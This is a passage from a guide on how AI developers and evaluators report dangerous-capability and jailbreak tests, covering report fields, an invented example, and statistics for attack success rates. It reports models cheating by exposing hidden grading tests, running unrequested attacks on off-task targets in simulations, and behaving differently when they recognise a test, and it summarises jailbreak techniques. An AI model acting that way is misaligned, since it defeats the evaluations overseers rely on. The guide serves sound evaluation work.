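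| Results and interpretation | Typical and best scores, uncertainty, baseline, conclusions and disagreements | Analysis and reporting | Uncertainty and signs that the model recognised the test | Uncertainty, limits and conflicts of interest |

ISED also refers evaluators to a report template from CAISI, and warns that templates must be flexible enough for different kinds of test. The future of a US template is uncertain. According to ExecutiveGov's *NIST Renames AI Consortium, Invites New Members*, a task group in NIST's AI consortium will develop standard templates for documenting models and their tests. NIST has also renamed CAISI, as NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* explains. The Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety Are Reporting* (2026) reports that the centre has no permanent leader and has stopped publishing its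 research.

### Purpose and threat model

A report should start by stating who might cause which harm and where the model would help them. In McCaslin and colleagues' example for this field, a small group with about $15,000 and at most undergraduate science training tries to make a dangerous pathogen. The developer assumes that a lack of practical laboratory skill is a major obstacle for such groups, so it tests whether the model can work out why an experiment failed.

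Once the developer states this assumption, a biologist can dispute it or point out that the questions cover the wrong techniques. If a report gives only a score for "biology", the biologist has no basis for either objection, and readers can't tell whether a low score should reassure them about novices, trained scientists or neither.

A safety report should state what the evaluators chose to measure and why. The National Fair Housing Alliance, a US civil rights group, learned how much these choices matter when it tested whether language models steer home buyers by race. In *Comment Letter on NIST Draft Guidance on Automated Benchmark Evaluations* (2026), the group and its co-signatories wrote that these choices, made at the beginning, were the highest-stakes decisions. Evaluators can run a benchmark flawlessly and still miss discrimination if it wasn't designed to detect it.

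The measurement network also asks evaluators to state what their definition leaves out and to measure distinct skills separately. For instance, a test of "help with cyberattacks" could combine finding a flaw with exploiting it. A model that was excellent at finding flaws but useless at exploiting them would then get a middling score that described neither skill accurately.

### The result that would change the decision

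Before running a test, the evaluator should write down which result would raise concern and which would remove it. Otherwise, a developer that sees a worrying score can nearly always find a reason to set the threshold just above it.

Showing that a model has a dangerous skill and showing that it lacks one often require different tests. McCaslin and colleagues give the example of a multiple-choice test on laboratory problems, on which science undergraduates average 60%. Answering these questions is probably much easier than helping with real laboratory work, so a model that scores below 60% very likely lacks the dangerous skill. A score above 60% is only weak evidence that the model has the skill, so the developer should test further. Success on a very hard test is worrying, but failing one is only weak evidence that the model lacks the skill.

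A developer also needs a rule for combining test results. In another STREAM example, the developer raises its risk rating if the model meets at least three of five conditions, such as beating the average human expert on two benchmarks or improving novices' results by 30 percentage points. The developer gives this rule to the UK AI Security Institute and CAISI before testing. It may still depart from the rule if it learns something new, but it has to say so, and both organizations can compare its final reasoning with the original rule.

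Few single tests can settle whether a model is dangerous, and STREAM doesn't require them to. If a test played only a minor part in the decision, the developer can say so and omit the threshold. This exemption is sensible, but a developer could misuse it by calling a test minor only after the model has done alarmingly well on it.

### Exact model version

Developers often test several versions of a model in the weeks before release. A report should state which version produced each result and whether that version was the one released. Earlier versions are often less capable, so without this field a reader may take a reassuring result from one of them as evidence about the released model. Under STREAM, a developer that tested only an earlier version should estimate how much the released model differs in capability. The developer could compare the two on another benchmark or explain how much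 further training the released model had.

Even the right model name may not fully identify what was tested, because several companies may offer the same model. The measurement network warns that providers can differ in how much text they let the model read at once, and that they may store its parameters less precisely to save computing power. Both can reduce the model's performance, and an outside evaluator who tests a degraded copy may wrongly conclude that the model lacks a dangerous ability. The network advises evaluators to name the provider, compare results from a small early sample with published scores and investigate any large difference.

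### Safeguards on or off

A developer should list the safeguards that were active in each test and describe any attempt to bypass them. Without that list, a reader may mistake effective filters for a lack of dangerous knowledge in the model. McCaslin and colleagues also want to know how many questions the model refused and how hard the testers tried to bypass the safeguards, for example in hours of work.

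Testing only the version without safeguards may miss the worst case, because that version does not always score higher. McCaslin and colleagues point to OpenAI's report on its o1 model, where the version with safeguards did better on two chemical and biological tests. Removing a model's tendency to refuse can apparently damage its other abilities, which is a reason to test both versions.

In September 2026, the UK AI Security Institute published a result that readers could easily misunderstand without a field listing the safeguards active during testing. *GPT-6 Astra ran simulated supply-chain attacks in UK government tests* (The Next Web, 2026) reports that, in a full simulation, a pre-release version of Astra carried out an attack nobody had requested, on targets outside its task, in 29.2% of runs, compared with 6.3% for GPT-5.6 Sol. The institute tested Astra with OpenAI's cyber classifiers,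 the filters that detect and block dangerous hacking, switched off. The 29.2% is therefore evidence of what Astra tends to do when those filters are absent or fail, not an estimate of how often a customer's copy would complete such an attack.

The ranking was reversed in OpenAI's own exercise with planted targets, which was also run without cyber protections, and only Sol attacked. The scenarios differed, and the versions of Astra may have too. A reader who knew only that both tests measured "unauthorised attacks" could not make sense of the two results.

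### Harness and elicitation

The harness is the software around a model during a test, including its prompts, tools, memory and limits. It can change a score as much as a new model would. ARC-AGI-3 is a benchmark of unfamiliar game-like environments whose rules the model has to work out for itself. *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* (ARC Prize Foundation, 2026), from the foundation that runs the benchmark, gives two scores for Astra published on the same day. Astra scored 62.7% with the foundation's standard harness and 99.9% with a harness that used OpenAI's features for managing what the model keeps in view during a long task.

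ARC-AGI-3 is not a safety test, but the choice of harness could affect a safety test's result in the same way. If a developer had set a score of 80% as the threshold for a dangerous capability, the harness would have determined whether Astra reached that threshold.

ARC Prize treats the score from the standard harness as the like-for-like comparison between models. The higher score is better evidence of the most Astra can do, since a capable user could build a similar harness. The measurement network similarly says that evaluators should always grade different models' answers in the same way, but may need to prompt each model differently to find the most it can do. A safety report should ideally give one result from a common harness and another from the best harness the evaluators could find.

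STREAM calls for reports to include the prompts, tools, further training, number of tries and limits on time or length, so that readers can judge how hard the testers tried to draw out the model's abilities. McCaslin and colleagues give the example of an invented model that averages 47.3% under standard conditions. Extra software around the model raises its average to 52.6%. Allowing longer answers and keeping the best of five raises it to 63.7%. Reporting only the first figure would be accurate but would badly understate the danger.

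Evaluators can also tune their prompts too closely to particular questions, and the final score may then reflect those questions more than the model's general ability. The measurement network calls this one of the most common and consequential mistakes in elicitation. It suggests using two to five questions for first experiments, 70–80% of the questions for tuning, and the remaining 20–30% only for the reported result.

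With a small test of 100 questions, that split would leave only 20 to 30 to count towards the result, making it very uncertain. The network describes the percentages as a rule of thumb and says the number of questions used for tuning matters more than their share. For a small test, evaluators would often do better to tune on similar questions from elsewhere and keep the whole test for the result. In either case, the report should state which questions they used for tuning and which settings they tried and abandoned.

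### Test items and their origin

A report should state how many questions or tasks the test contains, who wrote them and what form the answers take. If the evaluator used only some of the questions or tasks, the report should also explain how the evaluator chose them. A developer that picked the 50 hardest questions out of 200 would get a lower score than one that used them all, and an outsider could wrongly conclude that its model was weaker.

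The answer format matters because a model can guess on a multiple-choice test. For its report on the o3 model, OpenAI changed ProtocolQA, an existing benchmark of laboratory protocols, from multiple choice to open questions to make it harder and more realistic. McCaslin and colleagues accept that such changes can improve a test, but they want developers to document them because readers will otherwise compare the new score with published scores from a different test.

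McCaslin and colleagues also ask developers to include at least one example question with an answer, and to say whether the example is typical. A specialist can often judge a test's difficulty better from an example than from a paragraph of description. The developer can black out dangerous details, as long as the reader can still see how complex the task is.

A safety report should state when the evaluators wrote the test questions and whether they published them, so that readers can judge the risk that the model had already seen them. Published questions can end up in the training data of later models, which may then recall answers instead of working them out. ISED proposes that evaluators keep a large share of each test private and use the private questions as a check on the public ones. If a model scores 90% on the public questions and 60% on equally difficult private ones, the public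 score probably overstates its ability.

Models can also find answers during the test. The measurement network lists several forms of this that it has seen, such as searching online for answers or finding a solution file left in the test environment. The report should state whether the model had internet access and whether anyone checked the records for cheating.

### The grader and its accuracy

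In a multiple-choice test, a program can compare each answer with a key. For longer answers, a person or another model has to judge whether the answer is good enough, and their mistakes affect the score. An answer key can also be wrong, so STREAM calls for reporting who wrote the key and whether anyone else checked it.

If people graded the answers, the report should include their qualifications, how many of them graded each answer, and whether they knew which answers came from the model. It should also include how often the graders disagreed and how the evaluator settled the disagreements. Frequent disagreement may mean that the instructions were vague or that experts don't agree on what a correct answer is. In the second case, a precise score would give a false impression of certainty.

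If a model did the grading, the report should name it, quote or describe its instructions, and compare its grades with those of human experts. Grading models are known to favour answers from models in their own family, so a developer that grades a new model with one of its older models should expect questions about this. In McCaslin and colleagues' example, three experts regraded 192 of 1,920 answers, and their grades correlated at about 0.8 with the model's.

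Even a high correlation, such as 0.8, doesn't show whether the grader is too strict or too lenient. A grader that scored every answer ten points higher than the experts did would still correlate perfectly with them. Evaluators should also report how often the grader accepted answers that the experts rejected, and how often it rejected answers that they accepted. On a safety test, a grader that is too strict is more dangerous, because it makes the model look less capable of causing harm than it is.

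NFHA had two problems with automated grading in its housing tests. People who checked the raw data by hand found invented content and faulty prompts that the automated scoring had missed. The company behind the grading model could also withdraw it, which would leave the testers unable to repeat their evaluation. A report should therefore give the grader's exact version, and the evaluator should keep a set of expert-graded answers for checking a replacement.

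### Human or other baseline

A score of 60% on a specialised test is hard to interpret without knowing how people do on it. If experts average 40%, a model that scores 60% could be a serious concern, but if first-year students average 90%, it probably isn't. Developers sometimes write that a model has reached "expert" level without describing the experts. A microbiologist may know almost nothing about the chemistry covered in the same test, so STREAM asks for participants' fields, education and experience.

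The conditions of the human test matter as much as the participants. People who are short of time, badly paid or forbidden to use the internet will probably do worse than they could, which would lower the baseline and make the model look more dangerous. McCaslin and colleagues therefore ask evaluators to report how long participants had, which tools they could use and what reward they got for doing well. They also ask evaluators to report whether people and the model took the same test, because people are often given a shorter version to save money.

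Developers may have good reason not to recruit people, for example if the test would be illegal or too expensive, or if earlier models have already far exceeded experts at the task. STREAM then accepts another point of comparison, such as a threshold agreed by a panel of specialists. A developer whose model is well behind the leading ones can also compare it with a more capable model already in use.

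Comparing each new model with the last can hide a gradual increase in risk. If each model is only slightly more capable than the one before, a developer can truthfully report a small increase in risk every time, even after its models have far exceeded a dangerous level. A developer that relies on such comparisons should also keep a fixed reference point, such as a score its experts found worrying three years earlier.

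### Results

A report should give the model's typical score, its best score, the number of times the evaluator ran the test and a measure of uncertainty. The best score matters because one dangerous answer may be enough to do harm, even if most answers are useless. In a STREAM example, an invented model averages 47.3% over ten runs but reaches 68.8% in its best run, with most of the extra correct answers in the two most worrying subjects.

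A best score is hard to interpret without the number of runs, because more runs give the model more chances of an unusually high one. A developer that ran a test 100 times would probably report a higher best score than one that ran it five times, even if both tested the same model.

STREAM also asks for results under different conditions, such as with and without safeguards or tools, or a statement that the evaluators didn't vary the conditions. Requiring the statement makes it harder for a developer to try several conditions and publish only the most favourable results. Evaluators should also keep complete records of the model's answers and the grader's decisions, since the measurement network warns that averages alone can hide faults in a test.

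### Limits and signs that the model recognised the test

Every test leaves something out, and the evaluator usually knows best what. A written test of laboratory knowledge can't show whether a novice could carry out a procedure. A test in English may not show how the model behaves in other languages. If the evaluator doesn't mention these limits, readers will tend to apply the result more widely than the evidence allows.

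A safety report should have a separate entry for the possibility that the model recognised it was being tested and behaved differently from how it would with real users. This limit is especially serious for tests of tendencies, which aim to find out what a model does when it believes its actions have consequences. If the model behaves well because it recognises the test, the result could be misleading however carefully the evaluators ran the test.

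Models were already good at recognising tests in 2025. Needham, Edkins and colleagues asked several models whether each of 1,000 prompts and transcripts came from a test or from real use (*Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated*, 2025). On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect separation, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 0.83 and a group of people scored 0.92. The models were better at recognising tests of tool-using agents than chat tests. These models are now old, and recognising a test when asked is different from noticing it unprompted. Still, the result is a good reason not to assume that a model mistakes a test for real use.

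The easiest sign of test awareness to measure is a remark by the model, in its answer or written reasoning, that it may be in a test. The measurement network asks evaluators to report such remarks and discuss how they might affect the result. Evaluators could give the share of runs that contained one and the model's results with and without those runs. If a model broke the rules in 10% of runs overall but in none of the runs where it mentioned a test, the true rate outside tests might be higher than 10%. However, a model can recognise a test without mentioning it, so evaluators who find no such remarks should not claim that the model was unaware. The network regards measuring this unspoken recognition as an open research problem.

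Developers should also disclose how uncertain they were about their conclusions. STREAM asks how long the safety team had to consider the results before release and whether its members disagreed. Users often find ways to improve a model's performance after release, so STREAM also asks developers to estimate how those improvements could affect the risk over the next three to six months, or 12 to 24 months if anyone will be able to download the model. These estimates may well be wrong, but regulators can use them to decide when to ask for new tests.

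### Conflicts of interest

ISED lists conflicts of interest among the minimum fields for every evaluation. An evaluator should state whether it developed the model, worked for the developer or had some other interest in the result. Without this field, readers may assume that "external testing" was independent even if the developer paid for the work, supplied the questions or kept the right to approve the report's text.

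STREAM has no criterion for conflicts of interest, but it asks for some of the relevant facts elsewhere. Evaluators have to name the graders' employers, and a developer that helped an outside organisation build a test has to describe its part. It would be better to collect these facts in one place and add who paid and who could stop publication. A conflict of interest doesn't make a result wrong, and nearly all first-party results involve one. Readers can use this information to decide which results most need an independent repeat.

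### A completed example

The developer (Fennimore Labs), its model (Larkspur 3) and all the figures below are invented. The example covers one test and would take up about a page.

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Purpose and threat model | The test measures whether Larkspur 3 can explain why laboratory procedures failed. It concerns a small group with undergraduate training that tries to produce a dangerous pathogen and gets stuck on practical work. All questions involve harmless organisms. |
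| Deciding result | On 2 March 2026, before testing, Fennimore gave this rule to a government institute: a score below 40%, the undergraduate average, rules out the capability. At 40% or more, Fennimore must run a trial with human participants before release. |
| Model version | Release candidate of 9 March 2026, and a version of it without refusal training. |
| Safeguards | Main test: no refusal training, all filters off. Second test: release candidate with all safeguards on. Nobody tried to bypass them. |
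| Harness and elicitation | Web search and a calculator, high reasoning effort, one try per question in each run. Two staff spent 60 hours improving the prompts on 40 other questions. |
| Test items | 120 open questions, all used. Five microbiologists at an outside firm wrote them in 2025, and a second expert checked each one. The firm has never published them. |
| Grader | Another company's model marked each answer as pass or fail. Two microbiologists regraded 120 of the 1,200 answers from the main test, without seeing its marks. The grader passed 9 answers that they failed, and failed 3 that they passed. |
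| Baseline | 30 biology undergraduates averaged 40%, and 15 microbiologists with doctorates averaged 58%. All had four hours, web access without AI tools, and a bonus for high scores. |
| Results | Main test, 10 runs: average 52% (95% confidence interval 44% to 60%), best run 57%. With safeguards on, 10 runs: average 2%, with refusals on 95% of questions. |
| Conclusion | The test does not rule out the capability. Fennimore will run the human trial before deciding on release. |
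| Limits | The test covers written advice, in English only. The model mentioned a possible test in 72 of the 1,200 answers from the main test. Its score on the remaining answers was also 52%. One of six reviewers considered the undergraduate threshold too low. |
| Conflicts of interest | Fennimore ran the test and paid the firm that wrote the questions. It could not change the questions. |

A reader can use the grader entry to check the conclusion. The grader passed six more of the 120 regraded answers than the experts did, which is 5% of the sample, so Larkspur's true average may be closer to 47% than to 52%. That is above 40%, so Fennimore's rule would still require the human trial. The 2% score with safeguards on doesn't remove that requirement, because nobody tried to bypass the safeguards.

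## Reporting results so that two models can be compared

### Sampling error

Suppose an evaluator draws 100 harmful requests at random from a much larger set, and the model gives harmful answers to 83. Another random sample of 100 would probably give a slightly different number. A confidence interval shows how far chance could have moved the result. If evaluators repeated the test many times and calculated a 95% interval each time, about 95% of those intervals would contain the model's true rate.

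The Wilson interval is a good choice for percentages because it stays sensible near 0% and 100%, where many safety results lie. For an observed rate r in n trials, with z = 1.96 for 95% confidence, its two ends are:

[r + z²/(2n) ± z × √(r(1 − r)/n + z²/(4n²))] ÷ (1 + z²/n)

For 83 out of 100, the interval is (0.849 ± 0.076) ÷ 1.038, or about 74% to 89%. For 830 out of 1,000, it narrows to 80.5% to 85.2%. Evaluators need about four times as many trials to halve the width.

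Many evaluators use a simpler formula, r ± z × √(r(1 − r)/n). It works fairly well for 83 out of 100, giving 76% to 90%. For 2 out of 100, it gives −0.7% to 4.7%, although a rate can't be negative. The Wilson interval for the same result is 0.6% to 7.0%, so the simpler formula also understates the worst plausible rate.

A test with no failures still leaves uncertainty about the true failure rate. If that rate were 1%, the chance of seeing no failures in 300 independent trials would be 0.99^300, or about 4.9%. An evaluator who sees none can therefore say, with 95% confidence, that the rate is below about 1%. Dividing 3 by the number of trials gives a quick estimate of this limit. No attack on the protected Claude Opus 5 succeeded in 129 browser scenarios, so the limit is about 2.3%, provided those scenarios were a random sample of the ones customers face. Showing that a rate is below 0.1%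 takes about 3,000 trials without a failure.

To compare two models, evaluators should calculate an interval for the difference between them. Suppose model A gives harmful answers to 83 of 100 requests, and model B to 75 of the same 100. If the results are treated as two separate samples, the difference is 8 points, plus or minus about 11 points (1.96 × √(0.83 × 0.17/100 + 0.75 × 0.25/100)). This interval includes zero, so B might be no safer than A.

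But both models faced the same requests, and both probably failed on many of the same ones. Suppose 10 requests worked only on A and 2 worked only on B. The margin is 1.96 × √(12 − 8²/100) ÷ 100, or about 7 points, and the interval for the difference runs from about 1 to 15 points, so B now looks safer. Readers can do this second calculation only if the evaluator publishes results for each request, or at least the number of requests on which the models differed.

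### The number of attempts

If each attempt succeeds with probability p, and no attempt affects another, the chance that k attempts all fail is (1 − p)^k. The chance of at least one success is therefore:

1 − (1 − p)^k

If each attempt succeeds independently with probability p = 5%, an attacker given ten attempts succeeds at least once 40% of the time (1 − 0.95^10). Two developers with equally vulnerable models could therefore report 5% and 40% because one allowed a single attempt and the other allowed ten. A reader can calculate p from the success rate R over k attempts using p = 1 − (1 − R)^(1/k). For 40% over ten attempts, p is 1 − 0.6^0.1, or 5%.

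Real attempts rarely fit the formula this closely, mainly because some requests are much harder than others. The table compares two invented cases with the results VentureBeat cited for Claude Opus 4.5 in coding environments.

| Case | One attempt | Ten attempts | A hundred attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every request has a 5% chance per attempt | 5% | 40% | 99% |
| Half the requests have a 10% chance, the rest have none | 5% | 33% | 50% |
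| Claude Opus 4.5 | 4.7% | 33.6% | 63.0% |

In both invented cases the average chance of success per attempt is 5%, but the success rates after a hundred attempts differ widely. If every attempt on Opus 4.5 had an independent 4.7% chance, at least one of a hundred attempts would succeed about 99% of the time. The measured rate was 63%, which can't be calculated from the one-attempt figure alone. It suggests that nearly every attempt failed on some targets, while others took only a few attempts.

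Attempts can also affect one another. An attacker who learns from each refusal may have a better chance on the tenth attempt than on the first. If a model always gives the same answer to the same prompt, repeating that prompt achieves nothing.

How much a model's answers vary depends partly on its temperature, a setting that controls the randomness of its word choice. Chouldechova and colleagues tested two older Llama 2 models from Meta on 100 harmful requests at 49 temperature settings, collecting 49 answers per request at each setting. The one-attempt success rate stayed at around 20% except at the highest temperatures, while the share of requests with at least one success in 49 attempts rose with temperature. At higher temperatures, many requests became less likely to succeed on a given attempt, but others went from practically no chance to a small one, which made at least one success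 in 49 attempts much more likely.

Testing each request only once can miss a weakness. Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026), in *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, sent 50 undisguised harmful requests to the smaller Llama 2 model. With one answer per request, none of their three graders found a harmful answer. With 100 answers per request, at the default temperature of a popular program for running models, a grading model found at least one harmful answer to 50% of the requests. One of the researchers read the answers and informally estimated the figure at about 42%.

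The best solution is to measure an attack's success at several numbers of attempts, such as 1, 10 and 100, and publish all the results. Nguyen and colleagues recommend a curve of this kind, and also recommend giving the undisguised requests as many attempts as the attack gets. Otherwise, readers can't tell how much of the attack's success comes from the disguise and how much from the extra attempts.

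### Errors by the grader

Two numbers describe a grader's mistakes. Sensitivity is the share of truly harmful answers that the grader marks as harmful. The false-positive rate is the share of harmless answers that it marks as harmful by mistake. If p is the true rate of harmful answers, the rate the grader finds will on average be:

observed rate = sensitivity × p + false-positive rate × (1 − p)

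If a grader has a sensitivity of 0.9 and a false-positive rate of 0.05, and a model gives harmful answers 2% of the time, the observed rate is 0.9 × 0.02 + 0.05 × 0.98 = 6.7%, more than three times the true rate. In 1,000 answers, the grader correctly marks 18 of the 20 harmful ones and wrongly marks 49 of the 980 harmless ones, so nearly three-quarters of the 67 reported "successful attacks" are grader errors.

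An evaluator who knows both error rates can reverse the calculation:

p = (observed rate − false-positive rate) ÷ (sensitivity − false-positive rate)

Here, that gives (0.067 − 0.05) ÷ (0.9 − 0.05) = 2%. The correction dates from 1978. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) adapts it to tests that a language model grades.

Evaluators have to estimate the error rates by having people label a sample of answers. Lee and colleagues give an interval that includes the uncertainty from both this sample and the test. Suppose people had labelled 100 harmful and 100 harmless answers to get the 0.9 and 0.05 above, and the test had 1,000 answers. Their interval for the true rate would run from 0% to about 6.5%. Labelling 1,000 harmless answers instead of 100 would lower the upper end to about 4.5%. When harmful answers are rare, extra labels on harmless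 ones help most, because false positives cause most of the error.

When results are this low, it is often easier to have people read every answer that the grader marked as harmful. In the example, they would read 67 answers and reject 49. That would leave 18 confirmed successes, and the evaluator would need to correct only for the harmful answers that the grader missed: 18 ÷ 0.9 = 20, or 2% of 1,000.

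A false-positive rate of 5% is realistic. *An Empirical Measurement of Jailbreaking Evaluators* (Mu, 2026) compared six graders with human labels on two sets of answers. The best was JADES, which splits a harmful request into smaller questions and scores how well the answer deals with each. Its false-positive rates were 5.8% and 3.9%.

Accuracy, the share of correct judgements, can make a grader look much better than it is. In one of Mu's sets, people had labelled 73 of 330 answers as successful attacks, so a grader that marked every answer as a failure would have been 78% accurate. The grader from a widely used test called JailbreakBench was 85.5% accurate, but more than a third of the answers it marked as successes were failures according to the human labels.

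Repeated attempts magnify the effect of false positives. If a grader wrongly marks 5% of harmless answers as harmful, and its mistakes are independent, a model that never gives a harmful answer will appear to fail on about 40% of requests within ten attempts. Nguyen and colleagues therefore advise evaluators to check the whole procedure, including how it picks one answer from many, and not just the grader's judgement of single answers.

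If the grader's error rates are the same for two models, its mistakes shrink the measured difference between them but don't change their order. With a sensitivity of 0.9 and a false-positive rate of 0.05, a true difference of 10 points is measured as 8.5. The order can change if the grader makes more mistakes on one model than on the other. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) warns against assuming that error rates measured on one model apply to another, and notes that when two models are nearly tied, even a small leftover error can put the wrong one ahead.

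### These test items and others like them

Suppose an evaluator runs 100 questions ten times each, and the model gets the same 83 right every time. Its score on these 100 questions is 83%, with almost no uncertainty. If a reader wants to know how the model would do on similar questions, only 100 questions provide evidence, and the interval is 74% to 89%. Treating the 1,000 answers as 1,000 independent trials gives an interval of 80.5% to 85.2%, as above, which is too wide for the score on these questions and too narrow for performance on similar ones.

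Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues call these two quantities benchmark accuracy and generalized accuracy in *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (NIST AI 800-3, February 2026). They analysed the results of 22 leading language models on three benchmarks: GPQA-Diamond, a set of difficult science questions; BIG-Bench Hard, which tests reasoning; and Global-MMLU Lite, which tests knowledge in several languages.

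The common method averages the scores for all the questions and calculates the uncertainty from how much those scores vary. NIST's *New Report* explains that this gives valid intervals for generalized accuracy but overly wide ones for benchmark accuracy. Some pairs of models differed significantly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalized accuracy. A developer could therefore truthfully report that its model scored higher than another on a test without good evidence that it would do so on other questions of the same kind.

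For most safety decisions, performance on similar items matters more than accuracy on the benchmark itself. Attackers won't limit themselves to the evaluator's 100 requests, so a narrow interval for those 100 would give false assurance. Benchmark accuracy is more useful for checking whether an update made a model worse on a fixed set of tests.

Keller and colleagues also tried generalized linear mixed models. These are statistical models that estimate the ability of each language model and the difficulty of each question together. A simple version uses log-odds, the logarithm of the chance of success divided by the chance of failure:

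log-odds of success = ability of the model − difficulty of the question

A model with an ability of 1.6 correctly answers a question of average difficulty (0) about 83% of the time. If the difficulty rises to 1, the log-odds of a correct answer fall to 0.6 and the probability falls to about 65%.

This method can give better estimates of uncertainty. It separates differences between questions from inconsistency on the same question, so ten answers to one question don't count as answers to ten questions. It also uses all 22 language models' results to estimate how hard each question is, which helps show whether a low score reflects a weak model or unusually hard questions. In Keller and colleagues' analysis, the mixed models gave about the same estimates of generalized accuracy as the simple average, but with narrower intervals.

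The narrower intervals depend on extra assumptions, usually including one about how difficulty varies between questions. If those assumptions are wrong, the intervals may be too narrow. NIST notes that evaluators can check some of the assumptions, and can also use the difficulty estimates to find faults in a benchmark. On GPQA-Diamond, the question writers' difficulty labels were only weakly related to how hard the questions were for the models.

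Safety tests have more layers than this, because evaluators often run several attacks on each request and group the requests by type of harm. The UK's AI Security Institute argues that ignoring these layers can make a model look more or less capable than it is. Defence testers have a similar problem when they try out equipment over a few days. According to Mobility Engineering Technology's *The Purpose of Mixed-Effects Models in Test and Evaluation*, mixed models let them account for differences between days and still draw conclusions about other days. Similarly, a safety evaluator who uses only four attack techniques gets little evidence about a fifth, even from thousands of attempts.

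The pattern of failures matters even when two models have the same average score. In *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026), Princeton researchers note that one AI agent may always fail on the same tasks while another fails on different ones each time. A developer can find and fix the first agent's failures much more easily. Suppose one model always gives a harmful answer to the same 5 of 100 requests, and another has a 5% chance of doing so on every request. Both fail on 5% of attempts, but after ten attempts at each request, the first will have failed at least once on 5 requests and the second on about 40. The Princeton researchers ran each task five times and recommend reporting how much the results for each task vary.

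### The scoring rule

Evaluators sometimes agree about what a model did but disagree about whether it should count as a success. In June 2026, METR (2026) published an evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol that included its 50% time horizon, which is the length of software task, measured by how long a skilled person takes, that a model completes half the time. Sol often cheated. In some tasks, its submissions contained code designed to reveal the hidden tests that METR would use to mark its work. METR detected more cheating by Sol than by any other public model it had tested with the same harness.

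| How METR counted attempts with cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| As failures, its standard method | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Not at all | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As successes | Over 270 hours | None given |

All three estimates come from the same runs, yet the highest is at least 24 times the lowest and lies far outside the first interval of 5 to 40 hours. A confidence interval accounts for chance but not for the choice of scoring rule, so readers who saw only the first row could not tell how much that choice mattered.

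The choice also affected Sol's rank. According to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn't measure it*, an estimate of 11.3 hours put Sol roughly level with Claude Opus 4.6 and behind Claude Mythos. An estimate of over 270 hours would have put it far ahead of both, but METR's tasks are too short to measure a time horizon that long reliably.

Counting cheating as failure shows how often the model does the work as instructed, but may hide that the model can do it without cheating. Counting it as success gives the same credit for breaking the test as for solving the problem. Leaving those attempts out removes the tasks on which the model cheated most. Doing so left METR with no data for several of the long tasks that would have been most informative about Sol.

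METR did not consider any of the three figures a robust measurement. It relied on other benchmark results and the long-term trend to conclude that Sol was not far ahead of other leading models. An evaluator with a similar problem should publish the result under each reasonable rule and the number of attempts affected.

### Whether attack success rates can be compared at all

Chouldechova and colleagues argue that attack success rates often provide no sound basis for saying that one model is safer than another, or one attack stronger. They compare the problem to a medical trial in which doctors report two-year survival for a new drug and three-year survival for the old one. A higher survival rate for the new drug wouldn't show that it was better, however many patients were tested.

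They set two conditions that together are enough for a fair comparison. The rates must estimate comparable quantities, with the same kind of harmful request, the same powers for the attacker and the same rule for combining attempts. The test must also measure those quantities accurately, which requires requests that are actually harmful and a grader that judges the answers correctly.

One of their examples breaks the first condition. An earlier study reported that its attack, Generation Exploitation, succeeded on 89% of requests against a Llama 2 model, while a rival attack, GCG, succeeded on 31%. But the study collected 392 answers per request for Generation Exploitation and counted the highest-scoring one, while it collected only one answer per request for GCG. An attack with a 1% chance of success per attempt would succeed on 98% of requests if it made 392 independent attempts at each.

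Chouldechova and colleagues also questioned how much some elaborate attacks add. Chu and colleagues had tested 17 attacks with about 50 attempts at each request, but had tried each undisguised request only once. When Chouldechova and colleagues tried each undisguised request 50 times on the smaller Llama 2 model, at a high temperature, 83% succeeded. The best attack in Chu's study had reached 88% on that model, and most were below 60%. The two studies used different graders, so the figures aren't strictly comparable, but repetition alone may explain much of what the attacks achieved.

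To illustrate the second condition, they describe two models that each give harmful answers half the time, and a grader that judges 80% of each model's answers correctly. On the first model's answers, the grader has a sensitivity of 0.76 and a false-positive rate of 0.16, so the observed rate of harmful answers is 0.76 × 0.5 + 0.16 × 0.5 = 46%. On the second model's answers, the values are 0.90 and 0.30, which gives 60%, so a reader would see a 14-point difference between two equally safe models.

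Something similar may have happened with real models. In a study cited by Chouldechova and colleagues, a rule-based grader measured an attack's success rate as 24% on Claude Haiku and 40% on Claude 3.5 Sonnet. A ChatGPT-based grader reversed the order, with 64% for Haiku and 36% for Sonnet.

Defenders of attack success rates can argue that regulators and buyers have to choose between models anyway, and a flawed measure may still rank them roughly correctly. In *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0*, Maple, Yucel and colleagues (2026) acknowledge many of the criticisms but keep the measure because people understand it and can compare its results with earlier work.

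Nguyen and colleagues' results provide a partial test of this defence. They ran eight attacks on three small models and graded the answers in three ways. Keyword matching counts an attack as successful if the answer contains no standard refusal phrase. A trained classifier gives each answer a risk score. A language model, Qwen3, judges whether the answer is specific and convincing.

The ranking of the attacks changed greatly with the grading method. Translating requests into languages such as Zulu and Scots Gaelic ranked first under keyword matching, with a success rate of 96.0%, and last under the Qwen3 grader, with 2.7%. Many answers from one of the models only translated the request back into English, without refusing or helping.

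Changing the number of attempts also reversed the ranking of two attacks on one model, Vicuna. An attack that repeatedly rewrites the request beat one that wraps it in a science-fiction story, by 64% to 32%. When Nguyen and colleagues gave the story attack five answers per request instead of one, and cut the rewriting attack from five separate searches to one, the story attack won by 66% to 16%.

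The ranking of the models held up much better. These are the averages over the eight attacks, calculated from Nguyen and colleagues' results:

| Grader | Vicuna | Qwen3 | Llama 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keyword matching | 87% | 74% | 45% |
| Trained classifier | 28% | 18% | 15% |
| Qwen3 grader | 47% | 23% | 10% |

All three graders ranked the models in the same order, even though they disagreed greatly about the attacks. The size of the differences between models varied by grader. Vicuna failed about twice as often as Llama 2 under keyword matching, but nearly five times as often under the Qwen3 grader. The study covered only three small models and 50 requests, and one model was run with different settings. Nguyen and colleagues did not repeat the whole experiment and do not claim that the differences are statistically significant.

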